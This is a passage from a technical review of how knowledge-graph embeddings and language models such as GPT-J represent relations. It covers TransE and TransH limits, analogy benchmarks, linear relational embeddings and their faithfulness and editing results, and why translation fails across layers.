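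Chains of hypernyms are one-to-many as well, since *cat* has both *feline* and *mammal* above it. A model can handle this by judging a proposed pair instead of computing the object from the subject. *Rot-Pro* (Song, Luo and Huang, 2021) projects the vectors of both words onto fewer dimensions and compares the results. *Cat*, *feline* and *mammal* can then have different vectors, as long as they match in the dimensions the projection keeps. The model can also rotate the subject's projection before the comparison, but for a transitive relation the rotation must be zero or a whole number of turns.

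If *cat* matches *mammal*, then *mammal* wrongly matches *cat* too. *HousE* (2022) makes this criticism and leaves one-way transitive relations, such as hypernymy, as an open problem.

Another option is to use several matrices. In *Learning Semantic Hierarchies via Word Embeddings*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2014) found that the offsets between Chinese words and their hypernyms form clusters. For example, the offset from *carpenter* to *laborer* was similar to the one from *clown* to *actor* but not to the one from *goldfish* to *fish*. They fitted a separate matrix for each cluster and judged a new pair with the matrix of the cluster closest to its offset. Since the choice of matrix depends on the proposed hypernym, the method can accept several hypernyms of the same word. The clusters also resemble what Proietti and Lenci later found for wholes and parts.

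### The criticism of TransE

Research on knowledge graphs reached the same limits through TransE, the translation model from 2013. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Knowledge Graph Embedding by Translating on Hyperplanes*, derived them for many-to-one, one-to-many and symmetric relations (they call the last kind reflexive). Their own model, TransH, first removes one direction w, a vector of length 1, from both subject and object:

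s′ = s − (w · s)w

o′ = o − (w · o)w

It then requires s′ + b to be close to o′. Mozart and Bach can now differ along w and still both map to *composer*, and two objects of one subject can also differ along w.

Wang and colleagues tested both models on FB15k, a set of facts from the database Freebase. The table shows how often each model ranked the missing member of a fact among its top ten candidates.

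| Relations | Object, TransE (%) | Object, TransH (%) | Subject, TransE (%) | Subject, TransH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All one-to-one | 43.7 | 65.5 | 43.7 | 66.8 |
| All many-to-one | 66.7 | 83.3 | 18.2 | 28.7 |
| All one-to-many | 19.7 | 39.8 | 65.7 | 87.6 |
| Person and spouse | 18.5 | 42.6 | 18.5 | 35.2 |
| Person and sibling | 21.1 | 36.8 | 21.1 | 63.2 |

A translation can't represent many-to-one relations exactly, yet TransE finds their objects more often than those of one-to-one relations. One likely reason is that many-to-one relations tend to have fewer possible objects. TransE does badly in the other direction, when it is given the shared object and has to find one of its many subjects.

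The result for spouses is better evidence that the exact limits matter in practice. Marriage is symmetric, and most people have only one or two spouses, so symmetry is a more likely explanation for such a low score than cardinality. I put less weight on the result for siblings because all four percentages are multiples of 1/19, so the test may have included only 19 sibling facts.

TransH also does much better on one-to-one relations, where the limits on many-to-one and one-to-many relations don't apply. Wang and colleagues suggest that better vectors for some entities improve predictions about the entities connected to them. So removing those limits may not explain all of the gains on the other relations.

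### When approximate answers are enough

The proofs assume that s + b equals o exactly. Nayyeri, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Understanding The Effect Of Loss function On Then Performance*, point out that most of the limits disappear if s + b only has to be within some distance of o. For example, let *sofa* be at (0, 0), *couch* at (0, 2), and b be (1, 0). Adding b to either word gives a point 2.24 away from the other, so with an allowed distance of 2.5, the relation holds in both directions even though b is not zero.

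But sofa + b is only 1 away from *sofa*, so the same radius also makes every word its own synonym. This always happens when both directions of a pair fall within the radius, because b then can't be longer than the radius, and adding it to any word gives a point within the radius of that word. Analogy tests hide this problem because they exclude the words in the question as possible answers.

Nayyeri and colleagues also retrained TransE with a different objective. On FB15k, the retrained model ranked the right answer in the top ten 87.2% of the time, compared with 47.1% for the original. It still represented each relation as a translation, so that geometry can't have been the main cause of the original's low score. The gain was much smaller on FB15k-237, a harder version without inverse relations, where the score rose from 42.0% to 45.3%.

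Their results on WordNet facts show that two models can have similar top-ten accuracy even when one tends to rank the right answer higher. They compared the retrained TransE with a variant that uses complex numbers and can represent symmetric relations exactly. Top-ten accuracy was 47.5% for TransE and 49.8% for the variant, but the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first, was 0.20 for TransE and 0.39 for the variant. BATS counts only the first answer, so it is stricter than most tests on knowledge graphs.

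A model that can represent a relation may still fail to learn it. *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (2020) cites tests in which HolE did surprisingly badly on symmetric relations in FB15k, even though it can represent any consistent set of facts.

The search for the nearest word explains how a translation can succeed on many-to-one relations. Let p be the predicted point s + b, and let o₁ and o₂ be two possible answers. The difference between their squared distances from p is

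‖p − o₁‖² − ‖p − o₂‖² = ‖o₁‖² − ‖o₂‖² − 2p · (o₁ − o₂)

Only the part of p that lies along o₁ − o₂ affects which answer is closer. If Mozart and Bach differ only in directions unrelated to the difference between *composer* and *philosopher*, the search can return *composer* for both. The search therefore does part of the flattening that an affine map needs a matrix to do.

This fails when the vocabulary contains other composers. The difference between *composer* and *Haydn* depends heavily on what distinguishes individual composers, so the details of Bach's vector again affect the result. Drozd and colleagues found this error when they asked for Bach's occupation.

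### One right answer per question

Analogy tests rely on assumptions about relations that go beyond cardinality. *Insights into Analogy Completion from the Biomedical Domain* (Newman-Griffis, Lai and Fosler-Lussier, 2017) describes three usual ones. The first is that a question has a single right answer, but flu can cause both a cough and light-headedness. The second is that the two pairs are related in all the same ways. *Brother* and *sister*, like *husband* and *wife*, link a male word to its female counterpart, but the first pair are siblings and the second are married. The third is that the example pair makes clear which answer is wanted, but given *apricot* → *stone*, the corresponding part of a trumpet could be its mouthpiece, its valves or its slide.

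The second assumption matters even when each word has only one counterpart. If the offset from *husband* to *wife* reflects marriage as well as gender, it will differ from the offset from *brother* to *sister*.

To relax these assumptions, Newman-Griffis and colleagues built a test with 25 medical relations. They accepted any correct answer and, in one version, averaged the example's offset over all of its objects. The average number of correct answers per question ranged from 1.0 to 10.4 across relations. With 3CosAdd, most relations still scored below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

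Having several right answers per question can't fully explain low accuracy. The relation *regulates* averaged 1.0 right answers per question and also had low accuracy, though the right answers often ranked fairly close to the top.

### Zero error from random vectors

The logical form of a relation also affects the errors that Nedumpozhimana and colleagues measured on their extended version of BATS. They call a relation linearly encoded if there are two matrices L and R such that

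Ls + Ro = 0

for every correct pair and for no incorrect one. This is broader than a matrix that computes the object from the subject. R can flatten the objects, so the criterion can accept several objects for one subject.

The error is the smallest possible average squared length of Ls + Ro over the correct pairs, given that the length must be at least 1 for every incorrect pair. It was 0 for inflectional and derivational relations and highest for lexicographic ones.

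They conclude that the embeddings encode changes of word form linearly, and that relations with several objects per subject are harder to encode. But much of this pattern follows from the lists of pairs and would hold for any vectors.

Consider three correct hypernym pairs: *dog* → *canine*, *dog* → *mammal* and *cat* → *mammal*. If L and R map all of them to zero, then

1. R must give the same result for *canine* and *mammal*, because both match *dog*.
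2. *Cat* matches *mammal*, so it must also match *canine*.

A cat therefore counts as a canine under this criterion. Kazemi and Poole (2018), in *SimplE Embedding for Link Prediction in Knowledge Graphs*, had already proved that the same restriction applies to translation models that use separate matrices for the subject and object.

The resulting error has a minimum that doesn't depend on the embedding. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the vectors that the criterion gives for the three correct pairs, in the order above. The incorrect pair *cat* → *canine* then gives

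x₁ − x₂ + x₃

This must have length at least 1, so the lengths of x₁, x₂ and x₃ must add up to at least 1. Their average squared length is then at least 1/9, and no language model could get a lower error on these three pairs.

One-to-one relations have the opposite problem, because they can reach zero error with meaningless vectors. Suppose a relation has 100 pairs and the vectors have 300 entries. If no subject's vector is a combination of the other subjects' vectors, and the same is true of the objects, one can choose 100 perpendicular vectors e₁ to e₁₀₀ of length 1 and find matrices such that

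Lsᵢ = eᵢ and Roᵢ = −eᵢ

Every correct pair then gives zero. A subject with the wrong object gives eᵢ − eⱼ, whose squared length is 2, so the error is 0. Random vectors almost always meet the condition. The GloVe test could include some random vectors, since Nedumpozhimana and colleagues gave them to words missing from GloVe's vocabulary.

A subject can have several objects without causing a problem if those objects belong to no other subject, because they can all share the same eᵢ. One derivational relation seems to fit this description. The largest derivational list has 202 correct pairs, and the largest number of incorrect pairs is 20,200. The total is 20,402, or 101 × 202, as one would expect from 101 subjects with two objects each. The error for this relation was 0, as it was for every other derivational relation.

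The criterion links subjects to wrong objects when two subjects share some of their objects but not all. If India is paired with both Hindi and English, and Jamaica with English, the criterion also links Jamaica to Hindi. Similarly, because a banana can be green or yellow, the criterion links anything else that is green to yellow. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues found that Hindi and Malayalam fit the country–language relation better than English does, and they explain this by the weaker association between English and India. The overlap alone could produce the same result.

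Overlap may also explain the differences among lexicographic relations. Whole–part pairs, where many wholes share parts, had errors between 1.11 and 1.30, while binary antonyms, which have fewer many-to-many pairs, had errors of about 0.33.

RoBERTa and ModernBERT had somewhat lower errors than GloVe on lexicographic relations, which Nedumpozhimana and colleagues take as a sign that newer models encode relations more linearly. But some of the difference may arise because RoBERTa's and ModernBERT's vectors have at least 768 entries, while GloVe's have only 300. Judging by the numbers of pairs, each lexicographic relation has about 650 different objects, so many of GloVe's object vectors must be combinations of others. The longer vectors give the matrices more freedom to fit the pairs.

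Nedumpozhimana and colleagues report no results for held-out pairs and no comparison with random vectors. Replacing every word's vector with a random one of the same length would show how much error each list produces by itself. Only the difference between that error and the measured error would be evidence about the embeddings.

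## Does an affine map decode relations better than a single offset?

A language model changes a subject's vector many times before it predicts the object, so a relation may still be easy for the model even if the word vectors have no consistent offset. Adding one fixed vector closely approximates part of this process for a few relations, while an affine map approximates it well for many more.

### A vector that leads from China to Beijing

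In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) studied how GPT2-Medium, a small 24-layer model, answers questions such as "What is the capital of Poland?" after one example. After each layer, they took the hidden state at the last position and checked which token the model would predict if it stopped there. The top token was "Poland" from layer 15 to layer 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 on. The feed-forward network in layer 19 changed the prediction by adding a vector to the hidden state.

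They then tested whether the same vector works for other countries. They gave the model a meaningless text that repeats a country's name among random words, such as "table mug free China", and replaced the outputs of its last six feed-forward networks with the vector. The correct capital became the top prediction for 21.3% of countries. A capitalization vector (*brown* → *Brown*) succeeded for 53.5% of words, and a past-tense vector succeeded for 7.8% of verbs. When the correct capital did not come first, it still usually moved up, on average from about tenth place to about third.

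For 37% of countries, the vector made no real difference. In other cases it led to the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia, which suggests that the vector partly favors cities in general. The model has also processed the name *China* through many layers before the vector is added, so the hidden state may already contain information about Beijing. The experiment therefore shows that a fixed vector can bring out the answer, but not that Beijing lies at a fixed offset from China.

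Merullo and colleagues also looked for the switch from subject to object in six more tasks. They found it for adjectives with *un-* and for third-person verbs, but not for hypernyms of animals, people's nationalities or the languages of countries. They conclude that the model adds a fixed vector only for one-to-one relations. But the results were mostly negative for noun plurals, which are also one-to-one and are the standard example of a consistent offset in static embeddings. GPT2-Medium still got 73% of the nationalities right, so it must produce them some other way. In the larger GPT-J, the method worked well for capitalization but only weakly for capital cities and the past tense.

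Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, prove that a simplified transformer can learn to add such vectors from questions and answers. But their artificial data is built with a constant offset. Apart from noise and unrelated meanings, a subject's vector is 0.1g + h and its object's vector is g + h, where g stands for the relation and h for the individual pair, so every offset is 0.9g. The proof explains how training can find a constant offset that exists, but not which real relations have one.

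### How to build an LRE

Hernandez and colleagues measured how the model's output changes when the subject's hidden state changes, and built an affine map from the result instead of assuming a constant offset.

Let s be the subject's hidden state in a middle layer and F(s) the final-layer state from which the model predicts the object. F covers everything the model does in between, with the rest of the prompt held fixed, and it is far from linear. Close to a known subject s₀, however, a linear approximation may be good enough:

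F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀)

J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of F at s₀. The entry in row j and column k is the rate at which the j-th number of the output changes as the k-th number of the input changes. In GPT-J, both states have 4,096 numbers, so J has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns.

For the relation *plays the instrument*, the procedure is as follows:

1. Choose eight known pairs, such as Miles Davis and trumpet.
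2. For each pair, write a prompt that gives the other seven as examples and ends with an unfinished sentence, such as "Miles Davis plays the".
3. Run the model on each prompt. Record the hidden state sᵢ at the subject's last token and the output state F(sᵢ).
4. Compute the Jacobian Jᵢ at sᵢ and the bias F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ.
5. Average the eight Jacobians to get W and the eight biases to get b.
6. Multiply W by a scale factor β.

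The finished map is

LRE(s) = βWs + b

Hernandez and colleagues test the LRE by applying it to a new subject, such as the tuba player Carol Jantsch, and passing the result to the model's output layer. The LRE is faithful for this subject if its top token matches the full model's.

The scale factor β is necessary because the averaged Jacobian underestimates how much the output differs between subjects. Hernandez and colleagues checked this for a few relations. The real difference between two subjects' outputs was about 2.5 times the predicted difference for athletes and their sports, and 4.2 times for countries and capitals. They attribute this to layer normalization, which rescales hidden states, so the derivative predicts the direction of a change better than its size. They use a single β for each model. For GPT-J, β is 2.25, which gives a mean faithfulness of 59% across relations, compared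 with 43% for β = 1.

### An anchor and a subject term

For β = 1, the same map can take another form:

LRE(s) = mean F(sᵢ) + mean Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)

*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* calls the first term, the average output state of the eight examples, the anchor. Only the second term depends on the new subject, through its differences from the eight examples. If the anchor dominates, the map returns much the same object for every subject.

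An invented example shows how β can change the answer. The anchor gives *guitar* a score of 3 and *trumpet* a score of 2, because more of the eight musicians play the guitar. For Miles Davis, the subject term adds 0.5 to *trumpet* and subtracts 0.2 from *guitar*, so *guitar* still scores higher, at 2.8 to 2.5. If β multiplies the subject term by 2.25, *trumpet* scores higher, at 3.13 to 2.55.

In this example, β multiplies the whole second term, as in the 2026 paper. Hernandez and colleagues multiply only Ws by β and leave b unchanged. The two versions differ by the constant vector (β − 1) × mean Jᵢsᵢ, which can shift predictions toward some objects but is the same for every subject.

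Setting β to zero in the original version removes the subject, so the map gives the same answer for every subject of a relation. That answer still matches GPT-J's 17% of the time on average, because many relations have a few very common objects. This 17% is a useful baseline for the scores of complete LREs.

### Results for 47 relations

Hernandez and colleagues collected about 11,000 pairs from 47 relations and tested only pairs for which the model predicts the right object. They repeated each test 24 times with different sets of eight examples. The last column below shows the average of their relation scores in each category (for bias, six of the seven relations).

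| Category | Relations | Pairs | Pairs GPT-J gets right | Mean faithfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 26 | 9,696 | 4,652 | 48 |
| Commonsense | 8 | 374 | 219 | 64 |
| Linguistic | 6 | 806 | 507 | 78 |
| Bias | 7 | 213 | 96 | 83 |

The bias category covers stereotypes, such as the gender the model associates with an occupation. Most of these relations have only two possible objects, so a high score is easier to reach.

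Almost half of the relations have a faithfulness above 60%, but faithfulness varies widely within categories. The "successful edits" in the next table are the results of an editing test described below.

| Relation | Different objects | Faithfulness (%) | Successful edits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective and comparative | 57 | 98 | 94 |
| Country and largest city | 24 | 92 | 99 |
| Country and capital | 24 | 88 | 99 |
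| Object and its general class | 10 | 85 | 93 |
| Adjective and antonym | 95 | 69 | 86 |
| Person and instrument | 6 | 59 | 76 |
| Person and occupation | 31 | 49 | 66 |
| City and country | 21 | 44 | 89 |
| Company and headquarters | 163 | 21 | 49 |
| Person and father | 968 | 7 | 28 |
| Company and CEO | 287 | 6 | 31 |

Antonyms, general classes and occupations have scattered offsets in static embeddings, but an affine map decodes a fair share of them correctly. The gain also extends to relations outside this dataset. On BATS relations in the same model, Xia and Kalita found a faithfulness of 95% for morphological relations and 61% for all others.

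The relation between a company and its CEO is the clearest failure. GPT-J correctly names the CEOs of 69 companies, but neither the LRE nor any of the simpler methods that Hernandez and colleagues tried gets above 6%. Results were similarly poor at every layer and with other sets of examples. The worst relations tend to be those whose objects are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the model may have too many such names to encode linearly at a single layer, and so may find them in several steps.

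Some of the higher scores are less impressive than they look because the test compares only the first token of the object. The 69 universities in the dataset have just 37 different first tokens in GPT-J. In the 2026 replication on OLMo-3-7B, the model's answer was "University" for 54 of 91 people. An LRE can be faithful for all 54 without any information about where each person studied.

How well the LRE works also depends on the layer. For athletes and their sports, it works on hidden states from about layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J's 28 layers, and then its faithfulness drops sharply. The drop disappears if the prompt leaves out "plays the sport of", so that the sport comes directly after the name. One explanation is that the late layers replace information about the athlete with information about the next word, which in the shortened prompt is the sport itself.

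### Comparison with simpler maps

Hernandez and colleagues compared the LRE with four alternatives:

- Identity: pass the subject's hidden state directly to the output layer.
- Translation: add the mean offset of the eight examples.
- Linear regression: fit an affine map to the same eight pairs of states.
- LRE on the embedding: apply an LRE to the subject's vector before the model's first layer.

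The full LRE had the highest average faithfulness in all four categories. The poor results for the embedding show that the early layers add information about the subject that the map needs. The poor results for the translation show that a vector alone cannot replace the matrix.

The matrix's 16.8 million numbers come from the model's own derivatives at eight subjects, not from fitting to the right answers, and the test uses other subjects, so they don't give the matrix an unfair advantage. Faithfulness also stays about the same if W keeps only its 256 strongest directions. That takes about 2.1 million numbers, still about 500 times as many as a translation has.

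The result for capitals is stronger evidence than the result for sports. The dataset has only five sports, so the right answer for a new athlete has usually appeared among the eight examples. Every country has a different capital, so the map has to produce a city that was not in the examples. The result for capitals is still limited because each trial tests only 16 countries.

The regression baseline is easier to beat than it seems, because its eight example subjects differ along at most seven directions, while a Jacobian covers all 4,096. With more examples, fitted maps do much better. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) fitted affine maps on 80% of the subjects and tested them on the rest. The maps went from hidden states to the output vector of the right answer's first token. On facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata, they ranked the right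 token first 53% to 55% of the time in three models, compared with 14% to 18% for always giving the most common answer.

Their maps also did well on companies, for which two of Hernandez and colleagues' LREs had scored 21% and 6%. The mean reciprocal rank of the right token was 0.58, averaged over several relations and five models. A low LRE score is therefore weak evidence against a linear encoding, because a map estimated from eight derivatives can fail where a fitted one succeeds. Since 0.58 is an average over relations, it does not show that CEOs in particular are linearly decodable.

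A fitted map also has to beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) notes that faithfulness can be high just because the model and the map both give the same default answer. The paper's fitted maps beat the baseline by 33 to 37 percentage points on held-out subjects, so they do use information about the subject.

### What the matrix contributes

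The translation baseline assumes that the middle and final layers share one space, which puts it at a disadvantage unrelated to relations. If the layers use different spaces, adding a vector cannot convert between them the way a matrix can.

A fairer test would give every relation the same conversion matrix M and only its own vector:

o = Ms + b

If this did as well as a separate matrix for each relation, the offset would still be a good model of relations once both vectors were in the same space. Hernandez and colleagues did not test this. Their result also does not contradict that of Merullo and colleagues, whose vector acts late in the network, after information about the subject has reached the position where the model predicts the object.

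There is also a reason to expect a separate matrix to help. A subject takes part in many relations, so its hidden state has to contain many objects at once. Miles Davis's includes something about the trumpet, his birthplace and his occupation. In the simplest case, the state is a sum with one part for each relation:

s = A₁o₁ + A₂o₂ + … + A_R o_R

Here oᵣ is the object of relation r, and Aᵣ is a matrix that maps it to its own part of the space. A matrix can select the part for one relation and discard the others. Adding a vector cannot discard them, so the offset from subject to object depends on every other fact about the subject.

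Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can store facts in this form. They also trained such models on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with up to 16 relations. When the vectors had enough dimensions, a linear map for each relation recovered nearly all the objects from the subjects' vectors, even for subjects they had not used to fit the map. Because the facts were random, there was no reason to expect a common offset. A linear map can therefore decode a relation even when its subjects and objects are paired without any pattern.

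Ravfogel and colleagues could change one fact in their small models without disturbing the others. For pretrained language models, their evidence is only that linear maps can predict the objects.

### Changing the answer

A map that predicts the object does not prove that the model uses the same information. Hernandez and colleagues therefore used LREs to edit subjects. Suppose the aim is to make GPT-J continue "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar". They take the output state o′ of a subject who plays the guitar, such as Cat Stevens, and calculate a change to Miles Davis's hidden state:

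Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

They add Δs to the hidden state and let the model continue. The edit succeeds if "guitar" becomes the top prediction. In practice, they invert only the strongest directions of W, 68 for capitals and 243 for antonyms, because the weak directions are mostly noise and a full inverse would magnify that noise.

The edits succeeded 81% of the time on average, well above the mean faithfulness of 59%. In the relations examined layer by layer, the edits worked about as well as replacing the subject's hidden state with another subject's, such as Miles Davis's with Cat Stevens's. Writing the vector for "guitar" into the subject's position gave different results, so the edit does more than insert the answer.

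This test is easier to pass than the faithfulness test. An LRE has to produce the right token by itself, while an edit only has to move the hidden state far enough in the right direction for the rest of the model to produce it. This may be why edits succeed 89% of the time for the relation between cities and their countries, although faithfulness is 44%. The edit test also involves only W, because the bias b is part of both o and o′ and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

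Across relations in GPT-J, faithfulness and the success of edits correlate at 0.84, which suggests that an LRE that predicts well describes something the model uses. But 0.84 is close to the highest value the method could give, because Hernandez and colleagues chose β to make the two scores agree and chose the layer for each relation to make the edits work. The correlation is 0.58 with β = 1, and 0.74 with layers chosen for faithfulness.

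LREs can also recover an answer that the model does not give. Hernandez and colleagues wrote prompts that state a falsehood twice, for example that the capital of England is Oslo, and then begin the same sentence again. GPT-J completed only 2% of them correctly. The LRE for capitals typically still gives London when applied to the hidden state of the last mention of England. Over 11,891 such prompts, LREs ranked the right answer first 54% of the time. The subject's hidden state evidently still encodes the fact even when the rest of the prompt leads the model to a different answer.

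### Relations or properties?

An LRE for food and its country of origin might extract a country from any hidden state it receives, not just that of a food. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* by applying each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation.

On the original 47 relations, most maps worked best on their own subjects, but several scored above 0.7 on another relation. (These scores count agreement with the correct object instead of the model's prediction.) Christ and colleagues then built a set of 79 relations with more overlap. The relations formed blocks within which the maps were largely interchangeable:

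- Three maps for the gender associated with a personality trait, an occupation or a university degree scored about 0.65 in any combination. On personality traits, the map for occupations even beat the map made for traits.
- Maps for the country of a landmark, a language or a food worked on one another's subjects.
- Maps for the antonyms of nouns and adjectives did too.
- Maps for chips and their makers worked for theorems and the mathematicians they are named after. In both cases, the map only has to repeat part of the subject's name.

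Scores were zero between blocks that share no property. The blocks also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract general properties, such as gender or country, and do not represent specific relations.

Some of the overlap has a simpler explanation. The map for a word's first letter works on superlatives because many superlatives start with the same token as the adjective. The gender result is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a score of 0.65 is not far above chance when there are two possible answers. The country block is better evidence because there are many possible countries. Maps did not always transfer within groups of relations that seemed natural. No map for one age relation worked on another, and the gender maps split into one block for roles and another for people's names.

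Christ and colleagues also compressed the maps, which is possible if many of them overlap. Separate matrices for 47 relations contain about 788 million numbers. A shared model with fewer than a million did better than LREs built from derivatives, whose mean score was 0.41. But this comparison used the shared model's training pairs, so it could have memorized many of them. On new subjects from the larger set, its mean score was 0.42, compared with 0.30 for always giving the most common object. It could also produce maps for relations it had not seen, but usually only if its training data included a nearly identical relation. Arithmetic was an exception. After training on relations such as "plus 6" and "minus 3", the model scored 0.96 on additions and subtractions it had not seen.

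Even if swapping whole maps between two relations works, the model may still distinguish the relations. For example, the country of a food and the country of a landmark have different subjects, so the two relations never require different answers for the same subject, and one map can serve both. A stricter test would use two relations with the same subjects and the same kind of object but different answers.

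*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* runs such a test on OLMo-3-7B, using 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. It splits each LRE into the part that depends on the subject, βWs, and the constant part, b, then combines the constant part from one relation with the subject part from the other. It does the same with the sport and team position of 24 athletes. The table shows how many correct objects each combination produced for the relation that supplied the constant part.

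| Relation of the constant part | Subjects | With its own subject part | With the other relation's subject part | Constant part alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country and capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Country and largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Person and position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| Person and sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 6 |

With the constant part b for capitals, the map produced 12 capitals, even with the matrix for largest cities. So the LREs do distinguish the two relations, largely through b. The matrix seems to bring out the cities associated with a country, and b seems to determine which of them the map outputs. This fits the idea that matrices extract general properties, but it contradicts the claim that the complete maps do only that.

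A matrix from a neutral prompt, "… is known for", worked nearly as well for athletes, with 21 correct sports and 18 correct positions. For countries it gave only 7 correct capitals and 4 correct largest cities, so the matrix does depend on the relation in some cases.

The test is small, and because the relations in each pair are closely related, it does not show whether the matrix for capitals would also work for currencies. The full LREs found only 12 of the 22 capitals, far below the 87.5% faithfulness for capitals in the same paper's main test. In many countries the capital is also the largest city, so an ordinary test cannot always show whether a map has learned the right relation.

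If the result holds for more relations, each relation would need its own vector but could share a matrix with others. A single offset would then be unable to model the full mapping from subject to object, but the added vector would still account for much of the difference between relations.

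## Why does translation fail on morphology inside a language model?

Xia and Kalita found that translation, which adds a fixed vector to a subject's middle-layer state, does not reproduce the plurals, past tenses and derived words that GPT-J predicts. Multiplying the state by a matrix reproduces most of them. Translation did better on encyclopedic and lexicographic relations. This is the reverse of what one would expect from static embeddings, where inflectional relations have the most parallel offsets. Encyclopedic and lexicographic relations have less consistent offsets in word2vec.

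### Four approximations of the same step

Xia and Kalita turned BATS into a test for language models by writing a prompt for each relation that fits all of its pairs. They left out comparatives and gradable antonyms because of preprocessing problems. For every other relation they built an LRE from eight pairs, which they kept out of the test. The subject's state s came from one of layers 3 to 9, and the output state o from the last layer. They then compared four ways of getting from s to o:

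| Name | Formula |
|---|---|
| Affine LRE | βWs + b |
| Linear LRE | Ws |
| Bias | s + b |
| Translation | s + mean(o − s) |

Despite its name, the bias method still uses the subject representation s, to which it adds a vector b. This b is the mean of o − Ws, so it is the offset for Ws, but the method adds it to s without applying W.

| Relations | Model | Ws (%) | βWs + b (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
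| 14 morphological, English | GPT-J | 90 | 95 |
| Non-morphological, English | GPT-J | 40 | 61 |
| Plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese | Llama-7b | 56 | 68 |
| Thing and color, other languages | Llama-7b | 19 | 70 |

For thing and color, the bias method scored 45%, more than twice the score of the matrix alone. On morphology, the paper's main text clearly reports that both additive methods failed, although one appendix caption suggests the opposite for the bias method. Results for English in Llama-7b were similar to those in GPT-J, which makes it less likely that the pattern comes from GPT-J's unusual design, in which attention and the feed-forward network run in parallel instead of in sequence.

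The 90% average probably overstates how well the matrix works. It covers only 14 of the 20 morphological relations in BATS. Xia and Kalita mention prefixes and "active form" subjects as exceptions. BATS has three relations with prefixes and two that start from an *-ing* form, which is probably what they mean by active. These five and the untested comparatives account for all six missing relations. Xia and Kalita also used the best layer for each relation, which raises every score in the table somewhat.

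The small gap between 90% and 95% is partly due to the choice of β. Multiplying an output state by a positive number doesn't change its top token, so the affine LRE's predictions converge to the linear LRE's as β grows. Hernandez and colleagues used a β of 2.25 on the same model, but Xia and Kalita set it to 7, which gives b less influence in the affine LRE.

### A constant offset that looks inconsistent

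An offset in word2vec is the difference between two vectors from the same space. The test in GPT-J compares a middle-layer vector with a final-layer vector, and this change of layer alone could make a translation fail.

Suppose two singular nouns are at s₁ = (1, 0) and s₂ = (0, 1) in the middle layer, and adding v = (1, 1) to each gives its plural. Between the middle and final layers, the model applies a 90-degree rotation A, which moves every point (x, y) to (−y, x).

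| | First noun | Second noun |
|---|---|---|
| Singular, middle layer | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Plural, middle layer | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Singular, final layer | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Plural, final layer | (−1, 2) | (−2, 1) |
| Offset within the middle layer | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Offset within the final layer | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Final plural minus middle singular | (−2, 2) | (−2, 0) |

The offset is constant within each layer, but the two differences in the last row are 45 degrees apart. An affine map with W = A and b = Av = (−1, 1) produces both plurals exactly.

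The best translation adds the average of the last row, (−2, 1), and misses each plural by 1. Always predicting the midpoint of the two plurals, (−1.5, 1.5), misses by only 0.71. So a translation between layers can be worse than a constant guess, even for a relation whose offset is perfectly consistent.

How much worse depends on the angle. If the model rotates every direction by an angle θ, a translation misses the object by

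2 sin(θ/2) × ‖s − mean(s)‖

A constant guess has an error of ‖s − mean(s)‖. The translation has the same error at 60 degrees. It does better at smaller angles because it keeps some useful information about the subject, but at larger angles including the subject's vector makes the prediction worse than the constant guess.

### How different are the layers of a real model?

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, fitted linear maps from each layer's hidden states to those of the final layer and measured how far the maps rotate. In GPT-2 large, the map from the first layer's output had a median rotation of 46.3 degrees. If every direction turned by this angle, a translation would miss by 0.79 times the subject's distance from the average subject. This is better than a constant guess, but the error is still large when the nearest wrong answer may be another form of the same word.

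Hidden states at different layers differ by more than a rotation. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that their covariance, which describes the directions they vary in and by how much, differs more between layers that are further apart. Adding the same vector to every state doesn't change the covariance, so no translation can correct for this difference.

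A matrix can correct for much of the difference between a layer's hidden states and the final layer's. In *Jump to Conclusions*, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) fitted one matrix per layer of 48-layer GPT-2, using 9,000 Wikipedia sentences and without targeting any particular relation. Up to layer 44, applying the matrix recovered the model's own top token more than 20 percentage points more often than leaving the state unchanged. They did not test adding a vector alone. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the usual correction for a hidden state h as (I + A)h + b, where A can be any learned matrix, and treats A as the key part, without which the correction would be only a translation.

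These studies compare layers at a single token. Xia and Kalita's test usually also moves between tokens, from the last token of the subject to the position where the model predicts the object. The running total that links one layer to the next exists only within a position, so information about the subject has to pass through attention heads, and each head multiplies its input by its own matrices. A translation in effect assumes that the subject's vector arrives unchanged.

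The layers do differ in ways that would make a translation less accurate, but the 90-degree rotation is only an illustration. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, studied how 12-layer models get from their middle layers to an answer. The directions that represent concepts turn by about 29 degrees from one layer to the next, nearly as a rigid body. But the models mostly add the answer in late layers as new content, instead of rotating it into place. Between layers 8 and 11, the best-fitting rotation captures only 38% of the change, and 64% of the resulting state is content that no rotation of the earlier state could supply.

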